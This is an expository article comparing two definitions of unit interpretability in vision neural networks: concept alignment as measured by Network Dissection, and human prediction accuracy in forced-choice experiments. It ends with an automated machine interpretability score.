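# Concept labels versus predictable activations: two ways to define whether a network unit is interpretable

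## Units, activations and two meanings of "interpretable"

A neural network for vision turns an image into an output, such as a class name, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies in advance what each internal part will respond to. Interpretability research tries to find this out afterwards. Much of the work on vision networks studies one unit at a time. A unit is a part of the network whose value, called its activation, is a single number. Researchers collect the images that give a unit a high activation and try to state what those images have in common.

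Some units respond to one recognisable kind of thing. For example, one unit in a network that classifies places responds to table lamps, and one in a network that classifies objects responds to bicycle wheels. Other units respond to things with no evident connection. To compare networks, or to judge whether a training method makes them easier to understand, researchers need a criterion for when a unit is interpretable, and two are in use. Under the concept-alignment definition, a unit is interpretable if its activations match a concept from a given list of labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *Network Dissection*. Under the predictability definition, a unit is interpretable if people who have seen examples of its behaviour can predict its activation on new images. This definition grew out of experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary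 Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

### Units and their activations

Most of the early work concerns convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces one output channel, whose activation map is a grid with one number for each position in the image. Since the same filter computes every number in the map, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a common hypothesis that a channel's activations correspond to the presence of some feature of the input. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reserves "neuron" for the value at a single position, but many authors also use the word for a channel. Vision transformers process an image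 as a set of patches. For these models, Zimmermann and colleagues took their units from the feedforward layers, which apply the same computation at every patch position.

A unit's activation distribution describes how often the unit takes each value when a dataset is run through the network. Bau and colleagues pool the values over every position in every image. They then use only the top 0.5% of values, setting a threshold Tₖ for each unit k such that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005, where aₖ is the unit's activation. The activation range runs from the weakest value to the strongest.

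A layer with d units gives d numbers at each position, which form a vector in a d-dimensional activation space where each unit is one axis. A weighted sum of units is a direction in that space. Projecting the activation vector onto a direction gives one number per position, so a direction has an activation map and an activation range, as a unit does.

### Natural and synthetic images

The simplest way to inspect a unit is to look at the few images in a dataset that activate it most. Another way is feature visualization, which generates an image to activate the unit. A program starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. Practitioners therefore penalise high frequencies,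 shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce.

A dataset photograph contains many things at once, so it is hard to separate the cause of an activation from whatever usually accompanies it. A synthetic image makes the cause easier to isolate, but it may show only one facet of what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. A single optimised image for unit 143 of the layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. When an added term forced several optimised images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The dataset examples support this description, as they include a spoon with roughly the colour and texture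 of dog fur.

Researchers mostly use both kinds of image to show a unit's strongest activations. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that this practice may miss a feature that brings a unit to only 70% of its maximum. A dataset at least lets researchers sample the weaker activations too.

### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that the unit is not detecting some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because feature visualization shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a unit polysemantic only if intervening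 on its activations also changes the network's behaviour in relation to each of the concepts. The two definitions of interpretability contain no such causal condition, because they concern only when a unit activates.

A widely held explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than a layer has dimensions. The features then cannot each have their own axis, and their directions cannot all be perpendicular, though they can be nearly so. Each axis lies partly along many feature directions, so the unit on that axis responds to several features. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as unproven. They report work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, so the existence of such units does not establish superposition.

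If superposition is right, certain directions in activation space are better objects of study than the units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder maps a layer's activation vector h to a much longer vector z, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most components of z towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each component of z goes with one direction in activation space, a sparse autoencoder feature. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest components. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used that version on six vision transformers, with k = 38 and ten times as many features as dimensions, which came to 7,680 features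 for most of the models.

These features depend partly on the random seed used to train the autoencoder, so they are not quite fixed parts of the network. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder with a different seed, between 50% and 84% of the original features, depending on the model, had a counterpart in the new set with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Still, each feature has a value at each position, so researchers can apply either definition of interpretability to it, as they would to a channel.

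### Where the two definitions come from

Bau and colleagues started from the notion of a disentangled representation, one whose variables line up with the separate factors underlying a problem. Ideally, each unit would match exactly one human concept, so they define interpretability "in terms of alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts". Their set is Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A unit scores well when the area where it is most active overlaps the area that carries some label. A computer can make the whole comparison and output a word, whereas visualization methods produce images that somebody still has to interpret. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from Broden.

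Borowski and colleagues tested how much extremely activating images help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw such images and then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, without having to name the pattern. They were right in 92% of trials with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones, where guessing gives 50%. The study evaluated the reference images as a method of explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues later treated the share of correct answers as a property of the unit and called it the unit's interpretability score. However, the score also depends on which images are used to explain the unit and on who looks at them.

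The idea that understanding a model means being able to predict it predates these experiments. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, including simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, such as a decision tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Concept alignment resembles decomposability applied to units. Predictability derives from simulatability through forward simulation, an experimental task that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person receives an explanation and an input and has to give the model's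 output, whether or not that output is correct. Borowski and colleagues describe their own task as a forward simulation.

The requirement became much weaker. Lipton requires a person to carry out the computation. Forward simulation requires only predicting the result, and in the image experiments a participant only has to say which of two pictures produces the higher value in one unit inside the network. Someone could do this perfectly without knowing how the network computes that value.

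Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguished tests on people from "functionally-grounded" evaluation, which replaces people with a formal proxy and is most appropriate once human experiments have validated that proxy. Network Dissection is such a proxy, so experiments have to test whether overlap with Broden labels tracks human understanding. Colin and colleagues object that the method "conflates concept alignment with interpretability". Prediction tests can also fail, because a person may reach the right answer without understanding the unit. Researchers still define simulatability for language models as correct prediction of a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) similarly argues that a language model standing in for the human predictor can bypass the explanation.

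### Four kinds of unit

Neither definition implies the other. Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector of a concept when the intersection over union of the unit's active area and the concept's labelled area (the area they share, divided by the area that either covers) exceeds 0.04. A unit that is active over all of a concept's labelled area can therefore pass with almost 96% of its active area elsewhere. Conversely, a unit may respond to a pattern that people recognise at once but that is not on the list of labelled concepts.

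| Case | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled and predictable | Unit 13 of a network for classifying places, an example in Bau and colleagues | It responds to table lamps. Lamps are ordinary labelled objects, and a viewer can look for one in a new image. |
| Labelled but unpredictable | Unit 759 in layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on places, also from Bau and colleagues | It is among the network's best matches for a label, but responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. A viewer who has seen only jets will not expect the ellipsoids. |
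| Predictable but unlabelled | The high-low frequency detectors in early layers of InceptionV1, from Olah and colleagues | They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth variation on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. The pattern is simple once seen, but fits none of Broden's categories. |
| Neither | Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, from Olah and colleagues | No single label covers cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, and a viewer who has seen the cats has no reason to expect the cars. |

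The judgements about predictability here are based on published descriptions of the units, not accuracy scores, and two placements are arguable. A viewer who saw both jets and ellipsoids might settle on "white and rounded" and predict unit 759 rather well. Unit 55 might overlap enough with "cat" or "car" to count as a detector, which would move it to the second row. The word "predictable" is also awkward for some units. Colin and colleagues reproduce a trial from the earlier experiments in which the weakly activating images show that the unit does not detect corn. A viewer can pick the right photograph from that alone, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

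Differences between single units may partly cancel out over a whole model. Colin and colleagues tested separately whether people could point to where a feature is active in a new image and whether they could describe the feature in words. Some features were easy on one task and hard on the other. Across the six models, however, scores for pointing and for the plausibility of descriptions correlated at r = 0.84. Six models is a small sample, and a free description is a looser test than a match with a fixed list, because a person can describe a pattern that has no entry in Broden.

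### Why the choice of definition matters

The definition of interpretability determines which changes to a network count as improvements. Bau and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales each layer's activations during training. With batch normalization, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but interpretability by their measure seemed to fall significantly. They suspect that normalization lets training easily rotate the axes of activation space, so that concepts no longer line up with single units.

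They also tested rotation directly. Let f(x) be the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and g the rest of the network. They multiplied f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q to get r = Qf(x), and replaced g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the new network gives the same output as the old one for every image. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector dropped by 80%.

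Under the concept-alignment definition, rotation therefore destroys most of the layer's interpretability. It may do less damage under the predictability definition. A rotated unit is a random direction in the original activation space, and *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units. People might be able to predict the activations of some rotated units that match no concept label. For the same reason, batch normalization could also reduce interpretability less under this definition.

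Architecture raises the same problem. Bau and colleagues found that deeper networks appear to allow greater interpretability, while Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference among nine models and concluded that designers will have to aim for interpretability explicitly. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 human responses so that others could build automated measures and eventually train networks to score well on them. Such training would build the chosen definition of interpretability into the network. For example, a designer who optimised for overlap with Broden would have no incentive to preserve a high-low frequency detector, even if people could easily predict its activations.

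## How Network Dissection counts concept detectors

Network Dissection treats each unit as a crude segmentation model, a program that marks which pixels of an image belong to a given category. It tests every unit against every concept in Broden, and a layer's score is the number of distinct concepts its units detect. The procedure needs only a trained network and a labelled dataset, with no further training.

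### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), to cover simple properties such as colours as well as whole objects. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Broden has six categories of concept.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
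| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Individual pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Individual pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Individual pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report a total of 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. The table's rows add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category.

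The source datasets used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each concept corresponded to one English word. They ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that the original annotators marked as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black".

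### From activation map to label

The program runs every Broden image x through the network and records the activation map Aₖ(x) of every unit k. It then sets a separate threshold Tₖ for each unit, which only the top 0.5% of that unit's activations exceed, so units with generally large values gain no advantage over units with small ones. Zhou and colleagues kept the threshold strict to pick up specific concepts, since a looser one tends to match units with general concepts such as colours.

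An activation map is much coarser than a label. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the map is a grid of 13 by 13 numbers, whereas a label can follow the outline of a lamp. The program therefore enlarges the map to the label's resolution. It places each original value at the centre of the image region that can influence that value, then fills in the rest by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the nearest original values. The binary mask Mₖ(x) marks the unit's active area, which is every pixel where the enlarged map Sₖ(x) is at least Tₖ. Later steps use only this mask and ignore how strongly the unit was active at each pixel.

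The program compares this mask with Lc(x), the set of pixels labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union

IoUₖ,c = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ Lc(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ Lc(x)|

where |·| counts pixels and each sum runs over images. The division comes after the summing, so the score is one ratio for the whole dataset. An image with a large labelled area affects it more than an image with a small one.

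The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as c, because the source datasets labelled different things. A photograph from the texture dataset may contain a dog that nobody marked, and without the restriction, activating on that dog would lower a unit's score for dogs. The restriction also means that a unit's activations on images without object labels don't affect its score for any object.

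Suppose the relevant images contain 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them, the label "lamp" covers 8,000, and the two areas share 1,000. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083. That is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 80% of its active area lies outside lamps. Any overlap above 500 pixels would have been enough.

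Two fractions make it easier to see what the score combines. The concept share is the fraction of the unit's strong activations that show the concept, here 1,000/5,000 or 20%. Coverage is the fraction of the concept that activates the unit, here measured by area: 1,000/8,000 or 12.5%. They determine the IoU through

1/IoU = 1/(concept share) + 1/(coverage) − 1

which gives 5 + 8 − 1 = 12 in the example. The IoU can never be higher than the smaller of the two fractions. It also cannot distinguish between different ways of reaching the same value. A unit that was active on nothing but lamps, and only over one twelfth of their area, would also score 1/12. Someone looking through the strongest activations of that unit would see only lamps, whereas most of what they saw for the unit in the example would be something else.

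### Counting the concepts in a layer

If a unit's IoU exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, the program keeps only the label with the highest IoU. It then counts the distinct labels in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this count the number of unique detectors, and it fell by 80% when they rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

The number of detector units can be much larger. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report both numbers for object concepts in the last convolutional layer of two architectures. They trained each architecture once on ImageNet, whose images are sorted mainly by object, and once on Places, a dataset of scenes.

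| Network | Training data | Object-detector units | Distinct object concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet has more detector units when trained on ImageNet, but it detects more distinct concepts when trained on Places. Many of the ImageNet version's detectors duplicate one another, and dogs are their most common concept. In the longer account, Zhou and colleagues prefer to count distinct concepts because this better reflects the variety of a network's concepts. They acknowledge that this count might favour large networks. A layer with more units has more chances to match any given concept, so some of the difference between AlexNet and ResNet may come from size.

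### Testing the labels on people

IoU measures pixel overlap, so people could still find the highest-scoring label a poor description of the unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by comparing the automatic labels with descriptions that people had written for the same units. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories.

The written descriptions came from an earlier study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, each cropped to the region that activated it. They described the images' common theme in their own words and marked any images that did not fit it. Three people described each unit. For their comparison, Bau and colleagues used the most common description when the three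 people agreed and the most confident person's description when they didn't.

Raters then judged whether each chosen description was valid. Only units whose descriptions passed counted as interpretable and entered the comparison. For each of these units, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and a word or short phrase, and voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Human and automatic labels appeared in random order, and raters did not know which was which.

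| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Automatic labels rated descriptive | Human labels rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Raters accepted the automatic labels less often than the human ones at every layer. The acceptance rate for automatic labels was highest at conv5, the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the low rate at conv1 to the dataset, Broden, whose colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there. Zhou and colleagues report that raters at conv5 accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units but only 39% on the 23 texture units. Some of the mismatches are more differences of description than errors. For one conv4 unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk"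 and the human label was "horizontal lines".

The test included only units whose human descriptions raters had already accepted, which favours the human labels. It also means that the percentages do not apply to whole layers. If 71% of the 194 conv5 units tested had a suitable automatic label, that is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer's 256. Raters had rejected the human descriptions of the other 62 units, so the test does not measure how often Network Dissection assigns a confident label to a unit that people cannot make sense of. The published results are also not broken down by IoU, so they do not show whether labels just above 0.04 fit as well as labels far above it.

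The raters matched a phrase to patches they could already see and did not have to predict where or when a unit would be active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of scoring such labels, writes one common score as P(concept | unit is active), the concept share. The yes/no vote is a rough version of this score, restricted to the strongest activations. The same work treats predicting a unit's activation from the presence of a concept as a separate goal, called simulation. Consider a unit that is active only on red lamps. Raters who looked at its top patches would accept the label "lamp", but someone relying on that label would wrongly expect the unit to be active on white lamps too. The raters could not notice this problem because they never saw images on which the unit was inactive.

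### The 0.04 cut-off

Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.04 as the cut-off. Freiesleben (2023) calls the value "surprisingly low" in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical review of the evidence that single units represent concepts. He adds that even the best examples in the original work reach an IoU of only about 30%. The project's web page shows thirty selected units from three networks, with scores between 0.058 and 0.293, half of them below 0.14. Unit 759, the airplane detector that also responds to white ellipsoids, scores 0.144, so it would still count as a detector if the cut-off were three times as high.

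Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed 0.04 for any concept, but the counts by Zhou, Bau and Torralba do not support this. In the Places version, 774 of the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer are object detectors. That is 38% of the layer, not counting any detectors for textures, parts or scenes.

Bau and colleagues anticipated the complaint about the cut-off, stating that a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but that the relative order of the networks remains stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays with eight diseases as concepts, keeps 0.04 and likewise argues that the comparison between models is what matters.

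This is a reasonable defence of a ranking, but it does not justify calling any particular unit a detector or interpreting a count on its own. Researchers still report such counts. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the 0.04 rule to 512 learned directions in a small ResNet and reports 407 interpretable detectors for 269 concepts. A stricter cut-off could make both numbers much smaller.

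A unit can match a concept well and still score low, partly because the IoU is limited by how much of the dataset each one covers. If a unit is active on one fraction of the pixels and a concept covers another, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller fraction divided by the larger. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the dataset, while a unit is active on about 0.5%. A unit that was active only on that colour would score at most 0.005/0.09, or about 0.055, so with a cut-off of 0.1, no unit could count as a detector for an average colour.

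Zhou and colleagues mention two further causes. The enlarged activation map may be misaligned with the image by a few pixels. A unit may also respond to something more specific than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, so its activation covers little of the area labelled "chair". Chance overlap is far below the cut-off. If the 5,000 active pixels in the lamp example lay at random positions, about 40 of them would fall on lamps, giving an IoU of 0.003. A unit that passes 0.04 for a concept of that size is therefore associated with it, though perhaps only weakly.

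Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, raised the number of concepts to 1,825 and defined the active area by the top 1% of activations, but kept the IoU cut-off at 4%. Unit 150 of their scene classifier, a VGG-16, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. They then used a single threshold on the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet photographs of airplanes from all others. The balanced accuracy, which counts the two groups equally so that guessing gives 50%, was 85.6%. So a unit can overlap poorly with the outlines of airplanes and still be quite informative about whether an image contains one.

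In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and recorded their activations on ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Images of buses activated the units more on average than other images did. But the units missed many buses and responded to many other things, so Gale and colleagues concluded that these units should not be called object detectors.

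The two results are compatible because most images in a large dataset do not show the object in question. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If unit 150 is equally accurate on airplanes and on other images, about 14% of the other images activate it above its threshold, and these outnumber the airplane images that do by more than 80 to 1.

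## How human prediction accuracy is measured

Researchers who use the predictability definition score a unit by human prediction accuracy, the share of trials in which people correctly pick which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. The method requires a large set of images ranked by how strongly each one activates the unit, and people to look at some of them. Unlike Network Dissection, it doesn't require a list of concepts or labelled pixels.

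### One trial

A participant sees twenty images on a screen. The nine reference images on the left activate the unit weakly, and the nine on the right activate it strongly. Between them are two query images, one from each end of the unit's activation range. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues asked, "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?" The participant answers by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside one of the query images, which records both the choice and their confidence in it. A coloured frame then shows whether the answer was right.

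Participants do not need to know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told people without a technical background that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images", and asked which query image would be another favourite. The instructions in the 2023 study deliberately gave no hint about whether to look at colours, shapes or objects.

Suppose the unit responds to table lamps. The strong references might be nine bedrooms with lamps, and the weak references nine open landscapes. If the queries are a bedroom and a beach, a participant can choose the bedroom because it contains a lamp, because they think the unit responds to bedrooms, or because the beach resembles the weak references. The choice counts as correct in all three cases. Colin and colleagues found that people score above 50% even when the strong references carry almost no information about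 the unit.

### Choosing references and queries

A convolutional channel has a value at each position, so the experiments rank images by the mean over all positions in the activation map. Network Dissection keeps the positions separate and picks out the highest values, so the two methods can disagree about which images activate a unit strongly. For example, an image with a small lamp that produces a few very high values may have a lower mean than an image filled with a texture that produces moderate values everywhere.

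Borowski and colleagues took these values before the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An image at the weak end can therefore have a strongly negative mean, which is different from just lacking the pattern the unit responds to. The weak references may even share a pattern that lowers the unit's value. After the experiment, three participants said the weak references had been important in their decisions.

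For each unit, Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by activation and selected the 200 highest and the 200 lowest. They divided each group by rank into ten blocks of twenty, then randomly assigned one image from each block to each of twenty sets. Each set had nine references and one query from each end, and the spread of activations was similar across sets. Different participants saw different sets, so the result for a unit depended less on any single image.

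The queries were supposed to come from the most extreme block at each end. Borowski and colleagues later found that, because of a programming error, the strong queries had come from ranks 91 to 110. This probably mattered little, since those images are still in the top 0.3% of the validation set.

Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2023 but took their images from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million. They prepared twenty trials per unit. At each end of the unit's activation range, the 180 most extreme images served as references and the next twenty as queries, so both kinds came from the most extreme 0.02% of the dataset. They chose such extreme images to make the task as easy as possible, and accuracy drops sharply when the queries are even slightly less extreme.

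### Natural against synthetic references

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1. The query images were always natural photographs, while the reference images were natural, synthetic or absent. They included natural references only as a baseline for feature visualizations.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 of the units at random from the different branches of the network's nine modules and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Every participant did trials with all three types of reference.

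| References | Accuracy in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Natural | 92 ± 2% |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% |
| None | Close to 50% |

The margins are two standard errors. The result without references serves as a control, showing that the query images alone gave participants almost no clue to the answer. Natural references also made participants more confident and, on trials they got right, about 3.7 seconds faster.

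The second experiment varied how many references participants saw. It had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 other units. With one strong reference and no weak ones, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for natural images and 64 ± 5% for synthetic ones. With nine strong and nine weak references, as in the first experiment, it was 91 ± 3% for natural images and 72 ± 4% for synthetic ones. So the same unit can receive quite different scores depending on how many references participants see.

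Accuracy with natural reference images hardly changed between the two experiments, but accuracy with synthetic ones fell by ten points, as much as the gap between the two image types in the first experiment. The units and most of the participants were different, so the reason for the drop is unclear. Participants still predicted more accurately with natural images in both experiments. This advantage also held for experts and lay people, whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and for hand-picked and random units.

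Borowski and colleagues looked at individual units to see what made them easy or hard. The easy ones tended to have clear objects or shapes in their references, while the hard ones had varied references or patterns that did not correspond to human concepts. In many cases, the researchers were surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done so.

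### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Someone who knows which part of an image activates a unit should be able to predict how the activation changes when that part is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) based a second forced-choice task on this idea, again using InceptionV1, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

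Researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images that also strongly activated the unit, then tried to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study had 323 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of the researchers also did the task as an expert comparison.

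Without references, the crowd workers were right in 60 ± 3% of trials. Synthetic references raised this to 67 ± 4%, and workers did about as well with natural references or a mixture of the two. Blurring everything in the natural references except the most important patch, which showed workers where to look, gave no clear advantage over the other references.

People were 60% accurate without references, which suggests that they can partly solve this task with general rules, such as assuming that a unit responds to the main object in a photograph. References added only about seven points, compared with roughly forty for natural references in the original task. People can therefore be good at recognising the kind of image that activates a unit while knowing much less about which part of the image activates it.

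The comparison is not entirely fair, because two copies of one photograph differ far less than two photographs from opposite ends of the activation range. Accuracy in the covering task also depended on how much of the activation came from the covered patch. But the difference is too large to treat a score of 90% on the original task as evidence that people know what causes the activation.

The same study repeated part of the original experiment online and again found natural references more helpful than synthetic ones. This made it reasonable to run the task online, which would be necessary to compare many networks.

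### Nine models and 767 units

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task to compare the units of nine models:

- GoogLeNet, the smallest model, with 6.8 million parameters
- DenseNet-201, which is much deeper
- ResNet-50, in its standard form and in a wider one
- a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are small deliberate changes to an image that mislead a network
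- a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pairs of images and captions, on 400 million examples
- the same vision transformer trained without CLIP
- ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million parameters

For each model, the researchers first drew a layer at random, with equal probability for every eligible layer, and then drew a unit from that layer. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so those layers would have dominated a sample drawn from all units at once. With the two-step draw, layers count about equally toward a model's average score, but a unit in a layer of 64 channels is eight times as likely to be sampled as one in a layer of 512.

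In most of the convolutional networks, the eligible layers were the convolution and normalization layers and the outputs of skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In GoogLeNet, only the last layers of each module were eligible. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect their filters directly.

The researchers planned for 84 units per model and 30 responses per unit. To choose the number of units, they ran a pilot on two models, with themselves and other laboratory members as participants. The models' mean accuracies differed by ten percentage points, and the standard deviation between units was 15 points. They decided that a ten-point difference would matter in practice, and calculated that detecting one reliably would take 86 units per model. They settled on 84 so that the 2,520 trials for each model (84 units times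 30 responses) would divide evenly among 63 people doing 40 trials each.

The 30 responses to a unit consist of three responses to each of ten trials with different images. If a unit's true accuracy is p and the responses are independent, the standard error of its measured score is

√(p(1 − p)/30)

For p = 0.8, the standard error is about 0.073, so the 95% range is roughly 14 points on either side. Two units with measured scores of 75% and 85% could easily be equally predictable. The design is therefore much better for comparing averages over many units than for comparing individual units.

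The participants were again Mechanical Turk workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each did practice trials, then the 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones that served as attention checks. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who failed more than one attention check, finished in under 135 seconds, took more than 2,500 seconds, or picked the same screen position in over 90% of trials. They kept recruiting until 63 people per model and condition had passed.

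More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed every check. About a fifth of the rejected responses failed only because the worker had already taken part, but more than a third of all responses came from people who failed some other check. The published scores therefore come from people who understood the task and paid attention to it.

Zimmermann and colleagues released the data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). The dataset contains the choices, confidence ratings and response times for 767 units, and the images participants saw. It also includes the rejected responses separately, for development and debugging.

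Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two shortcuts, checking whether a unit is easier to predict when its activation map has a clear peak or when it is active on few images. Neither property was reliably related to accuracy. These properties were apparently not enough, so an automated measure would probably have to depend on what the images look like.

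### The machine interpretability score

The participant matches one query image to the strong references and the other to the weak ones. A program that estimates how similar two images look to a person can do the same task. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this with LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the internal activations of AlexNet. They gave it the trials from the 2023 study and checked whether it chose the same image as the participants. Agreement was best for early layers of ResNet-50, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

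Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed the idea into the machine interpretability score (MIS) in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They used a newer similarity measure, DreamSim, which turns each image into a vector using several vision networks fine-tuned on human judgements of which images look alike. The similarity f(q, e) of a query q and a reference e is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1.

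The calculation starts with the average similarity between a query and a set E of nine references:

s(q, E) = (1/9) Σ f(q, e)

where the sum runs over the references e in E. Let E⁺ be the strong references and E⁻ the weak ones. The next quantity measures how much more the query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The program computes this for the strong query q⁺ and the weak query q⁻. If Δ(q⁺) is larger than Δ(q⁻), the similarities point to the right answer. To obtain a probability instead of a yes or no, the difference goes through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows:

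p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The constant α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. A unit's MIS is the average of p over twenty trials with different images, constructed as in the 2023 study.

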